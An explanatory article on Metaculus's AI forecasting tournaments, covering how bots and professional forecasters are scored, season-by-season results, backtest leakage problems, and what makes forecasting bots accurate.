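# Metaculus's AI forecasting tournaments: bots against professional forecasters

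## How the tournaments work and how forecasts are scored

Metaculus is an online platform where people put probabilities on future events, from election results to changes in petrol prices, and earn a score once the outcome is known. Since July 2024 it has also run tournaments for bots, which are programs that use one or more large language models to research a question and submit a forecast without human help. Metaculus pays a team of ten professional forecasters, its Pros, to forecast some of the same questions. It chooses Pros who have strong records on the platform and a history of explaining their reasoning clearly.

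The series began as the AI Forecasting Benchmark and was renamed FutureEval in 2026. FutureEval also includes a separate leaderboard of language models. Each tournament, or season, lasted three months until mid-2025 and now lasts about four. Anyone can enter a bot, and the prize money is $175,000 a year (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026). In the newest results, from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), the professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of the best bots, a margin that chance could easily produce.

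Metaculus enters its own bots, the Metac Bots, which are a fair example of the basic design. A Metac Bot searches the news, puts the question and the search results into a prompt of about 30 lines, runs the prompt five times and submits a combination of the five answers. Other developers build much more around the model.

The tournaments were meant to test whether AI forecasts match those of experienced people. In its 2024 statement of method, Metaculus wrote that they did not. It expected the Pros to win the first season and the gap to narrow after that.

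### Why the questions are live

Most researchers who test language models as forecasters backtest them, because waiting for questions to resolve is slow. They take questions that have already resolved, try to restrict the model to information from before the outcome, and get a score the same day.

In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (September 2024), Phan, Zeng and colleagues announced a bot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they had evaluated with such a test. They believed that GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so they used 177 Metaculus questions about later events and let the bot read only articles published before a set date. The bot's accuracy was 87.7%, give or take 1.4 points, and the Metaculus crowd's was 87.0%. They reasoned that crowds of experienced forecasters are "for the most part superhuman", so the bot was too.

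Evidence against the claim appeared within days. Danny Halawi, who had worked on an earlier forecasting system, ran the same code on 324 questions that had all opened after November 2023. Readers quoted his results in the discussion of *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a copy of the announcement on the forum LessWrong. Halawi used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The bot got 0.195 and the crowd got 0.141. Halawi also found that GPT-4o had information about Mike Johnson replacing Kevin McCarthy as Speaker of the US House at the end of October 2023, which was the subject of a question in the Metaculus dataset.

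The date filter on the news search looked no better. One reader searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with a cutoff of October 1, 2023. The top result carried a date in August 2022 and contained updates from April 2024. (The same reader later noticed that the bot's code did check for tags showing when a page was last updated, so it may have caught some of these.)

FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasters and declared that interest, pointed out in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* that the bot beat the crowd only after a statistical correction to its probabilities, which the crowd's forecasts did not get. On the original questions, the bot's Brier score was 0.0999 before the correction, worse than the crowd's 0.0952, and 0.0934 after it, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus's synthesis of its own and other people's analyses. This problem does not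 depend on Halawi's rerun, which was posted in an informal social media thread. At least one reader wanted someone else to repeat the rerun before trusting it.

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measures how common leaks of this kind are. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, the researchers searched Google for pages from before the day the question opened. A language model then graded nearly 39,000 pages for information from after that day. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. One question asked whether North Korea would launch another missile of a certain type before 2024. The search returned a 2016 article on North Korean missiles whose text contained no later information, but a box of related articles on the page mentioned a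 launch in December 2023.

They also measured how much the leaks improve a model's score. A model scored 0.242 with leak-free pages, barely better than a constant forecast of 50%, and 0.108 with leaky ones. They ran this test on 93 questions for which Google had already turned up the answer, so the drop shows the effect of a bad leak rather than the effect of leaks on an average backtest.

Backtests can leak answers even when the forecaster cannot search. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster given this question in a 2025 backtest can work out that the answer is no, because it could not have resolved yes before 2026. Researchers also cannot easily avoid leaks from training data by using an older model. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*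 (2026) argues that a model free of such leaks would have to predate every question in the test, and would then be too outdated to stand in for the model being tested.

A question about next month avoids these problems because nobody has written the answer down yet, so the bots can search the whole internet without a filter. New questions each season also stop developers from tuning a bot to a fixed test. Paleka and colleagues call this kind of test the gold standard, but it takes months and yields few data points. Later claims that AI matches superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments) have again relied mostly on backtests. Metaculus thinks the most careful case is in the report on a system called AIA Forecaster. That system's live trial covered 64 prediction markets, which its developers considered too few to distinguish its accuracy from that of the market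 consensus.

A bot can't look up the outcome of a live question, but it could copy a good human forecast if it found one. Much of the tournament procedure exists to prevent such copying.

### One question from launch to resolution

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes in detail the spring 2026 season, which ran from January 7 to April 15. The season had 173 bots, more than a third of them Metaculus's own, and 327 questions, 30 of which Metaculus later annulled.

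A little over half of the questions were binary, so the forecaster gives a single probability of Yes. One asked whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026, and it resolved Yes. On numeric questions, the forecaster gives a probability distribution over a range of values. One asked for the average US price of regular gasoline in April 2026, and the answer was $4.103 a gallon. On multiple-choice questions, the forecaster divides 100% among the options. One asked how NOAA, the US weather and oceans agency, would rank the global temperature for March 2026 against earlier years. The options were warmest on record, second or third, fourth to tenth, and lower, and the answer was second or third.

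Metaculus picks the questions that both Pros and bots answer at random from each week's upcoming bot questions, with some constraints to space out the schedule. The Pros see each shared question first, in a private tournament that the bots can't access, and have three days to forecast. They can read each other's forecasts, argue in the comments and change their minds.

The bots can forecast only during the last hour and a half of those three days. Metaculus launches a bot question every two hours, day and night, so each program has to fetch, research and answer the question without human help. Metaculus hides the bots' forecasts too. When the window closes, it records each side's current forecast, and only that forecast counts. Both sides then wait until May for the results.

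Forecasting closes at the same time for bots and Pros, so both can use news up to the same minute, though a Pro has to come back and update to benefit from it. The ten Pros read and criticise each other's work for three days, which makes them closer to a committee than to ten separate forecasters. The bots have no such exchange. Whether this makes the contest unfair depends on its purpose. Metaculus said it paid the Pros because it wanted the best human benchmark it could buy.

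Developers may change their bots during the season, for instance by switching to a newer model, but the Metac Bots stay the same throughout.

### From a probability to a score

All the scores descend from the logarithmic score, or log score. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines it as the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = ln(p)

A forecast of 100% for the outcome that happens scores 0, the maximum. Any lower probability gets a negative score, and 0% would score minus infinity, so Metaculus keeps binary forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%. The scoring rule is "proper", which means that forecasters get the best average score by stating the probability they believe. For example, the chance of rolling a six with a fair die is about 17%. Forecasting 17% gives an average score of −0.45, while 5% gives −0.54 and 30% gives −0.50. At the extremes,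 a little more confidence can add much less to a score than it can take away. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and lowers it by 2.3 if not.

A raw log score mostly reflects how hard the question was. The peer score corrects for this by comparing a forecaster with everyone else on the same question. If p is the forecaster's probability for the actual outcome and p₁ to p_N are those of the N other participants, then

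peer score = 100 × (1/N) × Σ [ln(p) − ln(pᵢ)]

This is the same as 100 times the logarithm of p divided by the geometric mean of the others' probabilities. If three bots give an event probabilities of 80%, 60% and 40%, and it happens, their peer scores are about +49, +6 and −55. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, so a score means little unless you know who the other forecasters were. On the main site, the Community Prediction, which combines all users' forecasts and gives more weight to recent ones, averages 14.8. A bot's average of 14.8 against other bots doesn't show that it is as good as the Community Prediction, because its opponents are different.

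An ordinary peer score averages over the whole time a question is open. A spot peer score applies the same formula at a single moment, which in these tournaments is when the question closes. Metaculus ranks the bots by the sum of their spot peer scores, with 0 for any question they skip, so a bot can't rank first with just a few lucky answers.

The comparison with the Pros uses the head-to-head score, which is the spot peer score with only two participants. For a binary question that resolves Yes,

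head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot forecast / Pro forecast)

and for one that resolves No, the probabilities of No take their place. Zero means that the two sides did equally well, and a negative score means that the bots did worse.

Scores on a single question can be large. One question from the end of 2024 was whether Miami's lowest temperature in December would be at or above the highest in Anchorage, Alaska. The bot side, a single program that season, gave this a 12% chance, and the Pros gave it 86%. The question resolved Yes, so the bot scored 100 × ln(0.12/0.86) = −196.9. Had it resolved No, the bot would have scored 100 × ln(0.88/0.14), or about 184. Over 100 questions, the Miami score alone would lower the bot's average by about two points, which is more than the Pros' entire lead in either of the 2026 seasons.

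Season averages are much smaller. An average of −20 means that the Pros gave the actual outcome about 1.22 times the probability that the bots did, taking the geometric average over the questions (e^0.2 ≈ 1.22). At that ratio, if the bots gave the actual outcome 50%, the Pros would have given it 61%. An average of −1 corresponds to a ratio of 1.01.

A gap of about nine points is large. If events have a true probability of 50%, it is the average gap between a forecaster who always says 50% and one who is always 20 percentage points off, saying 30% or 70% at random. The second forecaster gains 33.6 points when the error happens to be in the right direction and loses 51.1 when it isn't, for an average loss of 8.7 points (Metaculus gives 8.9). If the true probability is 10%, answering 1.9% or 27% at random loses roughly as much. The bots trailed by more than nine points in most of the early seasons.

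### Turning ten forecasts into one

Metaculus combines the forecasts on each side into one team forecast. For a binary question, it takes the median of the members' probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, it takes the median for each option and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. For a numeric question, it averages the members' probability distributions, producing what statisticians call a mixture. If half the team expects gasoline to be around $3.90 and the other half expects around $4.20, the mixture has a peak near each price rather than a single peak at $4.05. If a member misses a question, Metaculus combines the forecasts of the remaining members.

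The method limits how much one bad forecast can hurt a team. One absurd answer in ten barely moves a median. An equal mixture of ten forecast distributions gives the true value at least a tenth of the density that the best member gave it, whatever the other nine predicted. The method does not correct errors that most members share.

Choosing the bot team takes more care. The Pros are chosen before the season starts, but the ten best of the 173 bots can be identified only from the results. If Metaculus picked them by their scores on the questions they share with the Pros, it would partly be picking the luckiest. Metaculus compares this to tossing 100 fair coins five times each. About three will land heads every time by chance, and it would be a mistake to conclude that those three are biased.

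Metaculus chooses the bot team using questions that the Pros don't answer. In spring 2026, it ranked the bots on 227 such questions and took the top ten. It then compared them with the Pros on a separate set of 100 questions, 99 of which were scored, so the bots' luck in the first set didn't carry over to the second. Comparing the two teams also requires only one test, whereas if Metaculus tested every bot against the Pros, some would win by chance.

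In the qualifying round, Metaculus gives some bot-only questions a lower weight because they are related to one another. If it asks whether mpox will reach each of 15 countries, the answers will tend to be correlated, and a bot that guesses the general trend correctly gets credit 15 times. In 2024, each question in a group of N logically related questions had a weight of log₂(N+1)/(N+1), so three related questions together counted as one and a half. In spring 2026, the same ten bots would have topped the leaderboard without the weights. All the questions that the Pros answered that season had a weight of 1.

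### Two weak spots in the numeric score

On a numeric question, no exact value has its own probability, so the log score uses the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true value. Metaculus adds a small constant, 0.01, to every curve and limits how sharp a peak can be. According to Metaculus's current *Scores FAQ*, peer scores can range from -691 to +691 on binary questions and from -408 to +408 on numeric ones. The limit of 408 is half of what the general formula would give for the highest and lowest curves Metaculus allows, so Metaculus evidently halves peer scores on numeric questions, presumably to keep the question types in proportion.

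A bot can sometimes raise its score by making its probability curve higher at the possible outcomes, without forecasting any better. One question asked how many commercial aircraft Airbus would deliver in a certain month, on a range from 0 to 150. The answer had to be a whole number, but Metaculus had set the question up as if fractions were possible. Some developers noticed and had their bots put all the probability in narrow spikes at the whole numbers, which Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution". If the spikes cover half of the range, the curve is twice as high at every whole number, which adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the log score before any halving. The Pros can't easily do the same because they shape their curves by clicking on a screen, while bots submit theirs as data.

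Metaculus removes the advantage by converting such questions to a discrete format, which scores the probability of each whole number directly, but someone has to notice the problem first.

The other weak spot is that some forecasts are too bad to score. If a bot puts almost none of its probability inside the permitted range, Metaculus's system rejects the submission, because the penalty would be enormous. The website doesn't let people enter such a forecast either, so Metaculus argues that humans and bots are on an equal footing. The rule is formally the same for both, but in practice it was bots that ran into the limit, and each rejection spares a bot the worst score of its season. Both flaws favour the bots. The rejections probably matter little for the comparison with the Pros, because among the Metac Bots it was mostly the weaker models that made these mistakes, and weak bots don't reach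 the top ten. Enterprising developers use spikes, and their bots might well be on the team, but spikes only affect numeric questions, which made up 27 of the 99 shared questions in spring 2026.

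## The gap between bots and professionals, season by season

Metaculus has published six comparisons between the best bots and its Pros, and the Pros scored higher in all of them. They led by about 9 to 20 points per question in the first four seasons, and by at most a little over one point in the two seasons of 2026. The scores below are the bot team's, so a negative number means the bots did worse.

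| Season | Bots entered | Shared questions | Bots in team | Head-to-head score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 55 | 113 | 9 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 (two-sided) |
| Q4 2024 | 44 | 96 | 1 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 (two-sided) |
| Q1 2025 | 45 | 96 | 10 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.0014 (two-sided) |
| Q2 2025 | 96 | 93 | 10 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.00001 (one-sided) |
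| Spring 2026 | 173 | 99 | 10 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.247 (one-sided) |
| Summer 2026 | 274 | – | 10 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (calculated) | 0.935 (two-sided) |

The 95% interval is roughly the range of true gaps that fit a season's results. The p-value is the chance of a lead at least that large if the two teams were equally accurate. Spring's p-value of 0.247 is one-sided, while summer's 0.935 is two-sided, meaning it counts leads for either team. A two-sided value is twice the one-sided value, so the spring figure comparable to summer's is 0.49. The Pros' lead was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold in Q3 2024, Q1 2025 and Q2 2025. The question counts for 2024 are sums of weights, because Metaculus gave related questions less than full weight.

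The summer interval is calculated from the published p-value. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for a lead of 0.26 points, which implies a standard error (how far chance typically moves the average) of about 3.2 points and a margin of about 6 points either way. The p-value for the change since spring, 0.784, implies almost the same margin.

Metaculus also ran a tournament with 134 bots in fall 2025. Metaculus's *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* covers how 39 of the developers built their bots, but the published series has no comparison with Pros for that season. Metaculus compared the spring 2026 result with Q2 2025, so these scores don't show whether the gap closed gradually or all at once between those two seasons.

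### What the Pros did better in 2024

Metaculus attributed part of the Pros' advantage in the first season to better calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The bots overestimated how likely events were, and those they gave a 29% chance happened 12% of the time. On the five questions where the bots lost the most points to the Pros, they forecast 70% to 75%, the Pros forecast much lower, and all five resolved No.

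The Pros were also better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, a skill forecasters call discrimination. Their average forecast was 36 percentage points higher on questions that resolved Yes than on questions that resolved No, compared with a difference of 21 points for the bot team. A developer can correct a bot's general lean towards Yes by lowering all its forecasts a little, but that doesn't improve its discrimination.

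The bots' forecasts were also inconsistent. Metaculus asked whether the value of all cryptocurrencies would be above $1.5 trillion on a certain date, whether it would be above $2 trillion, and whether it would be between the two. The second and third probabilities should add up to the first. Across similar sets of questions, the Pros' sums averaged 1.02 times the first probability, and the bot team's averaged 1.24 times. Most individual bots did considerably worse.

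In Q4 2024 the bot team was a single program, pgodzinai, written by a software engineer named Phil Godzin. It was well calibrated, without the earlier lean towards Yes, but the Pros still discriminated better, by 44 points to 26. They also seemed to be better at finding information. One question asked whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of the year. The bot gave a probability of 3%, and in its comments it put Nvidia's value at $1.2 trillion when it was $3.6 trillion. The Pros had the right figure and said 72%. Nvidia didn't finish first, so the bot gained 124 points despite its error.

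### The Q4 title and how readers took it

Metaculus published the Q4 results under the title "Bots Are Closing The Gap". The bots' score had improved by 2.4 points, from −11.3 to −8.9. The two published intervals imply a margin of error of about 14 points on that change, so the true gap could easily have grown.

The summary said that neither the Pros' lead nor the bots' improvement was statistically significant. Readers objected that this made things worse. One reader skimmed the sentence about a non-significant lead and concluded that bots were nearly as good as Pros, then realized on a slower reading that it didn't mean that. The reader pointed out that a study with a single question could also have found a non-significant lead, and would have shown almost nothing about who was better. The readers wanted the summary to give the size of the difference first.

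The author agreed that the title was a bit dramatic, and added that Q3 and Q4 had both given null results. This was wrong about Q3, at least for the Pros' lead, which was statistically significant. In Q4 the best estimate was still a gap of nearly nine points, but it was not statistically significant because 96 questions are too few to measure a gap of that size reliably. The measured gap more than doubled over the next two seasons.

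### Why the gap looked wider in 2025

All the questions in 2024 were binary, though Metaculus had converted some of them from numeric or multiple-choice questions. In Q1 2025 it began to ask those two types directly. The table gives the bot team's score on each type, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Question type | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | −9.8 (48) | −14.8 (55) | −2.51 (63) |
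| Numeric | −8.7 (20) | −23.2 (21) | 3.47 (21) |
| Multiple choice | −37.5 (24) | −32.9 (17) | −5.02 (9) |

These are small samples, and Metaculus gives no intervals for the numeric questions because the scores were too few and too irregular for its usual method. (The spring figure for numeric questions covers the continuous ones. There were 27 numeric questions in all, and the other six were presumably in the discrete format.)

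Still, the new question types explain much of the drop in Q1. The binary score that season, −9.8, was about the same as in 2024. Multiple-choice questions made up about a quarter of the questions in the Q1 column but more than half of the bots' total deficit. The new types explain less of the Q2 result, because the bots were also behind by 14.8 points on binary questions. But the five-point difference between the Q1 and Q2 binary scores, each based on about 50 questions, could easily be chance.

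The Pros may also have improved. By 2025 they had worked as a team for several seasons and had better AI tools for their research. The Pros whom Metaculus asked said the tools had helped less than learning to work together and adopting one another's forecasting methods.

The bots also seem to have improved relative to each other. Metaculus kept one simple bot running on GPT-4o through the first four seasons as a control, and it finished 4th of 55, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. Its rank is a rough measure of the other bots' progress, because OpenAI updated GPT-4o along the way and Metaculus changed the bot's news source after the first season. Newcomers also start in the middle of the leaderboard with zero points, so a bot with a negative score drops a place whenever someone joins. A similar bot running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell less steadily, from 13th to 42nd, then 34th and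 54th. Any improvement didn't show in the head-to-head score, because that score also depends on how good the Pros are and on how well the questions suit each side.

### Changes in the rules

Metaculus changed several other parts of the contest between seasons, and some of them could have moved the score.

In 2024, Metaculus chose the size of the bot team by testing teams of up to ten on the bot-only questions and using the size that scored best, which gave nine bots in Q3 and one in Q4. It later found an error in the Q3 calculation, which should have given ten bots, but this would have made little difference. In Q1 2025 it switched to a fixed team of ten, which it decided on before it knew the results. Judging by spring 2026, when the top bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten scored around −2, relying on a single bot may have lowered the bot side's score by a few points in Q4 2024.

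Metaculus also changed how it picked the questions for the Pros. In Q4 2024 it deliberately gave them somewhat harder and more uncertain ones. In Q1 2025 its staff picked them by hand to cover different themes and avoid related outcomes, and since Q2 2025 it has picked them at random. Easy questions shrink any gap, because the score is close to zero when both teams give the right answer a high probability. But the bots' worst result came in Q2 2025, the first season for which Metaculus reports random selection, so random selection can't explain the narrow gap in 2026.

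The time limits can't explain the narrower gap in spring 2026 either. The Pros had three days per question that season, up from two in both 2025 comparisons, and the extra day should have helped them if it made any difference. The smaller share of multiple-choice questions did help the bots, but only slightly. With the Q2 2025 mix of question types, the bots' spring scores would average about −1.6.

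The share of binary questions that resolved Yes rose from 20% in Q2 2025 to 33% in spring 2026 across the whole bot tournament. This might have favoured the bots, because a bot that overestimates how likely events are loses less when more of them happen. It is unclear how many of the top bots still did this by spring 2026, and the best one had already stopped in late 2024.

### Whether the narrowing is real

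Metaculus noted that the true gap might have been 15 points throughout the first four seasons, with the ups and downs due to luck. Averaging the four published scores, with more weight on the seasons with narrower intervals, gives −14.9, with a margin of about 5 points. If the true gap had been the same in all four seasons, luck would scatter the scores at least this widely about 31% of the time. So there is no good evidence that the bots gained or lost ground on the Pros between Q3 2024 and Q2 2025.

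The two scores from 2026, pooled in the same way, average −1.0, plus or minus about 3 points. That is 13.9 points better than the earlier average, plus or minus about 6. If nothing had changed between the two periods, a difference this large would occur by chance about two times in a million.

That last figure overstates the evidence because it assumes that the seasons differed only in the luck of individual questions. The question sets, the rules and the members of the bot team also changed. A cruder test treats each season as a single observation and compares the four early scores with the two late ones, so ordinary variation between seasons counts as noise. It gives a p-value of about 0.025. Even with only six data points, that is fairly strong evidence that the gap narrowed, and much better evidence than the 2.4 points behind the Q4 2024 title.

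The margin of error on the bots' score fell from 8.6 points in Q2 2025 to 3.6 in spring 2026, with about the same number of questions. Scores on individual questions must therefore have varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 18 points instead of 42, so the two teams must have been giving much more similar forecasts. The margin widened to about 6 points in summer 2026.

In spring the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, which kept the average close to zero.

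### Bots and Pros as individuals

In both 2024 seasons, Metaculus compared the Pros' median forecast with each bot that had answered more than half of the shared questions. All 34 of these bots lost in Q3 and all 32 lost in Q4. In each season the difference was significant for all but three bots.

Since then Metaculus has also ranked the bots and the individual Pros in a single table, by the sum of their scores on the shared questions. Pros took the top ten places in both Q1 and Q2 2025, and a Metac Bot came 11th each time. On Q1's 48 binary questions alone, one Metac Bot came 6th. In spring 2026 Pros took the top nine places, and the bots GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas came 10th and 11th, just ahead of the last Pro. In summer 2026, according to Wilson, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, and the other four of the ten Pros finished lower.

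The rankings show the same trend as the team scores, but they are weaker evidence. The number of bots nearly tripled between Q2 2025 and summer 2026, which makes it more likely that a few will rank high by luck. Ranking by the sum of scores also puts bots that miss questions at a disadvantage. In spring 2026, Preseen-Chestnut had a higher average score than six of the ten Pros but came 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Its average was also very uncertain, with an interval from about 11 to 35.

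In the spring rankings, the ten Pros averaged 22.6 points each, the top-ranked bot scored 20.5, and most of the other bots on the team scored well below that. Yet the two teams finished only 1.25 points apart, so combining the forecasts must have helped the bots more than it helped the Pros. This is probably because the Pros had already learned from each other before a question closed, and taking the median of ten similar forecasts changes little. The bots had worked separately, so their mistakes were more likely to cancel out.

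## What makes a forecasting bot accurate

By Q4 2024 the best bot, Phil Godzin's pgodzinai, was well calibrated, but it was still far worse than the Pros at distinguishing events that would happen from events that wouldn't. If 35% of questions resolve Yes, a bot that answers 35% every time is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it gives every question the same forecast. A forecaster who knows more can go closer to 0% or 100% and still be well calibrated. In Q4 the lowest fifth of the Pros' forecasts averaged 2% and the highest fifth averaged 87%, compared with 7% and 76% for pgodzinai.

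Godzin had used instructions to deal with some of the earlier mistakes. When Metaculus split a multiple-choice question into several Yes-or-No questions in Q3, bots often gave the options probabilities that added up to more than 150%. His bot therefore had a language model group related questions and forecast each group together. He also told the model in the prompt that it had been overconfident in the past and that only 35% of Metaculus questions resolve Yes. The bot ran GPT-4o three times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet five times, dropped the two most extreme answers and averaged the other six. None of these steps could supply a missing fact, such as Nvidia's correct market value.

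Developers can also adjust a model's forecasts after it produces them. One method, Platt scaling, fits a curve to a bot's past forecasts and their outcomes, then uses the curve to shift new forecasts. When Metaculus applied this method to bot forecasts from the first half of 2025, the average Brier score improved by 0.016 on binary questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. Both gains were statistically significant but small.

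Extremizing, a cruder method, uses a fixed formula to push every forecast away from 50%. This helps a bot that is too cautious but hurts one that is overconfident. Two of the developers quoted in Metaculus' *strategy advice from ai forecasting bot makers spring 2026* tried it and gave it up. Another developer switched to Claude Opus 4.6 halfway through the season and blamed a poor result on the new model's overconfidence, so a correction that suits one model may be wrong for the model that replaces it.

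### The same prompt with different models

Metaculus measures how much the choice of language model matters by giving its Metac Bots the same prompt and changing only the model. The prompt gives the model the role of a professional forecaster in a job interview. It contains the question, background, the rules for deciding the answer, a news summary from one search, and the date. Before answering, the model has to write down how much time is left, what the outcome will be if nothing changes, and how the question could resolve No or Yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world changes slowly most of the time.

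The differences between models were large from the start. Metaculus reported that in Q3 2024 the GPT-4o version of its Metac Bot came 4th of 55 bots and the GPT-3.5 version came last. In Q4 the version using the October release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 3.6 points per question, while the version using the June release averaged −9.9. A Metac Bot running on OpenAI's o1 won the bot tournament in Q1 2025, and one running on o3 came second in Q2.

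Metaculus concluded that the choice of model mattered more than anything developers built around it. The rankings don't quite establish this. Most competitors avoided o1 and o3 because of their cost, so the Metac Bots were often running a better model than their rivals, and nobody knows how much a skilled developer could have added to it. The o1 bot's win in Q1 2025 also depended on the question types introduced that season. When Wilson and Bash, who analysed the results for Metaculus, counted only the binary questions, outside developers took the top places.

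By spring 2026 the leading models were harder to separate. Metaculus ranked 65 Metac Bots against one another, and GPT-5.1 came first with an average score of 11.3. Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 8.9, GPT-5.2 8.6 and o3 8.5, and the intervals for all four overlapped. GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.2 ran at high reasoning effort. o3 was still competitive a year after placing second, and GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-5.1.

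### When scaffolding began to matter

Scaffolding is developers' term for everything they build around a model, including search tools, multi-step prompts and the averaging of several runs. The fairest way to measure its value is to compare a bot with the Metac Bot that runs on the same model.

In Q1 2025, a bot called twsummerbot, which used GPT-4o and let the model call tools as it worked, averaged 5.5 points per question. The Metac Bot with GPT-4o averaged −5.5. They finished 8th and 44th of 45, and their intervals didn't overlap. Most of the other prize winners were at best slightly ahead of the equivalent Metac Bot, according to Wilson and Bash.

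In Q2 2025 the clearest case was TomL2bot, whose developer had written the original Metac Bot prompts while working at Metaculus. TomL2bot averaged 9.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, against 4.6 for the Metac Bot, though this time the intervals overlapped. TomL2bot was also fairly simple, and its developer had put most of the work into the final prompt.

In fall 2025, 34 of the 39 developers who answered Metaculus's survey were using one of the most capable models available. With developers using similar models, Metaculus found that scaffolding made a much larger difference. The best standard Metac Bot came 14th of 134, and a Metac Bot with a more elaborate search came 10th. In spring 2026 the best Metac Bot came 18th of 173, the first time none had reached the top ten.

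Metaculus took the spring result as a sign that scaffolding was still improving. But 18th of 173 is the same relative position as 14th of 134, about a tenth of the way down the table. Differences in models may also explain part of the spring gap. Nine of the ten highest-placed developers who answered the spring survey used GPT-5.4, but none of the twelve best Metac Bots did. Developers could switch to a newer model during the season, while Metaculus kept its own bots fixed.

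Metaculus has estimated that good scaffolding raises a bot's score about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. In fall 2025, the five best scaffolded bots running GPT-5 beat the plain GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 points per question. Newer models were raising scores by about 0.9 points a month, so that lead equals 5.6 to 12.2 months of progress, and nine months is near the middle of that range.

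This estimate probably overstates how much scaffolding helps a typical bot. Metaculus picked the five bots because they had scored well, so some of their lead was luck, and the comparison leaves out developers whose scaffolding made things worse. One such developer had come 20th in fall 2025 with a simple bot. For spring, the developer added extremizing, blending with other people's forecasts, wider searches and a rule against forecasting when the bot found too little information. The bot fell to about 63rd. The developer hadn't tested the additions one at a time and couldn't say which had made it worse.

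### A winning bot and some expensive mistakes

GreeneiBot2, the winner in spring 2026, does much more research than a Metac Bot. It runs several searches in parallel, using AskNews for news, Perplexity for longer research reports and GPT-5 for web search. It also follows the links in a question's resolution rules and has a model read screenshots of the pages. Several model runs then produce forecasts. For numeric questions, the bot builds a full probability distribution, with spikes at particular values where needed. It checks that the forecast meets Metaculus's format rules and combines the runs.

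Metaculus relayed this description from the developer but didn't claim that any part of it explained the win. The ranking is also uncertain. The top ten bots, seven of them built by hobbyists, averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points per question. The intervals were about 8.5 points wide, which is too wide to conclude that GreeneiBot2 was better than the bot in tenth place.

The Q2 2025 winner, Panshul42, also put most of its effort into research. It wrote one report on how often similar events had happened and another on the details of the case at hand, searching Google and reading web pages in six or seven steps. Five runs of three models then made the forecasts. Panshul42 scored 5,899 points and the Metac Bot with o3 scored 5,131, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

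Some developers lose more points to reliability problems than to any flaw in their forecasting method. The developer of nostreambot, the best open-source bot in spring 2026, traced a loss of 80 points to a mistake about units on a single question. He estimated that he lost about 150 more by missing ten questions, which is about the gap between first and second place in spring 2026. Another developer added an expensive model that used up the daily budget in about four questions, and the bot answered 50% to everything after that. A third lost 90 points by not instructing the bot to assume that the event in the question had yet to happen.

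### Reasoning effort and search

Many models can use more or less computation to reason before they answer. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight scored better at the higher one. If the setting made no difference, the chance of that result would be 1 in 256. Among the pairs with published scores, the GPT-5.1 bot improved the most, from 4.6 to 11.3. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each gained between two and three points.

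All eight pairs answered the same questions, so the same luck could have affected all of them, and 1 in 256 overstates the strength of the evidence. In Q2 2025, more reasoning helped o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but o3 did worse on its high setting. Together, the two seasons suggest that extra reasoning usually helps by a few points.

The effect of search is harder to judge. Metaculus tested search providers over three seasons in 2025, and a different one came first each time, but the differences were not significant. In spring 2026 it ran eleven bots on the model DeepSeek-R1 with different search setups. Perplexity's Sonar Pro came first with 3.47 points, and AskNews scored 3.23.

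One of the eleven bots did no research. It scored below the AskNews bot, but their intervals overlapped. Because the test couldn't clearly separate AskNews from no research, it is too weak to rank the news services against each other. Stronger evidence that search matters comes from the live trial of AIA Forecaster, where removing search made the Brier score 3.6 times worse, according to Metaculus's synthesis.

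Several bot developers think research is now the main limit on accuracy. One wrote that many of their bot's mistakes came from not having the latest value of the quantity it was forecasting. This makes sense for questions about petrol prices or case counts, where the most useful fact is often a figure on an official page. A news summary may leave that figure out, but a bot that opens the page can find it.

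### What the developer surveys can show

After each season, Metaculus asks developers how they built their bots and compares the answers with the bots' scores. In spring 2026 it tested 33 features on up to 42 bots. Four features had p-values below 0.05, while chance alone would produce one or two. These four were using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast, checking similar questions or prediction markets, reading web pages directly, and spending more hours on development.

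None of the correlations was significant after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests. The strongest was between using GPT-5.4 and the average score, at 0.42, with a corrected p-value of 0.238. That roughly means that if Metaculus accepted results this strong as real, it should expect about a quarter of them to be false positives. Even a real correlation wouldn't prove that the model improved the scores, because developers who switch to the newest model may also be more careful with the rest of their bot.

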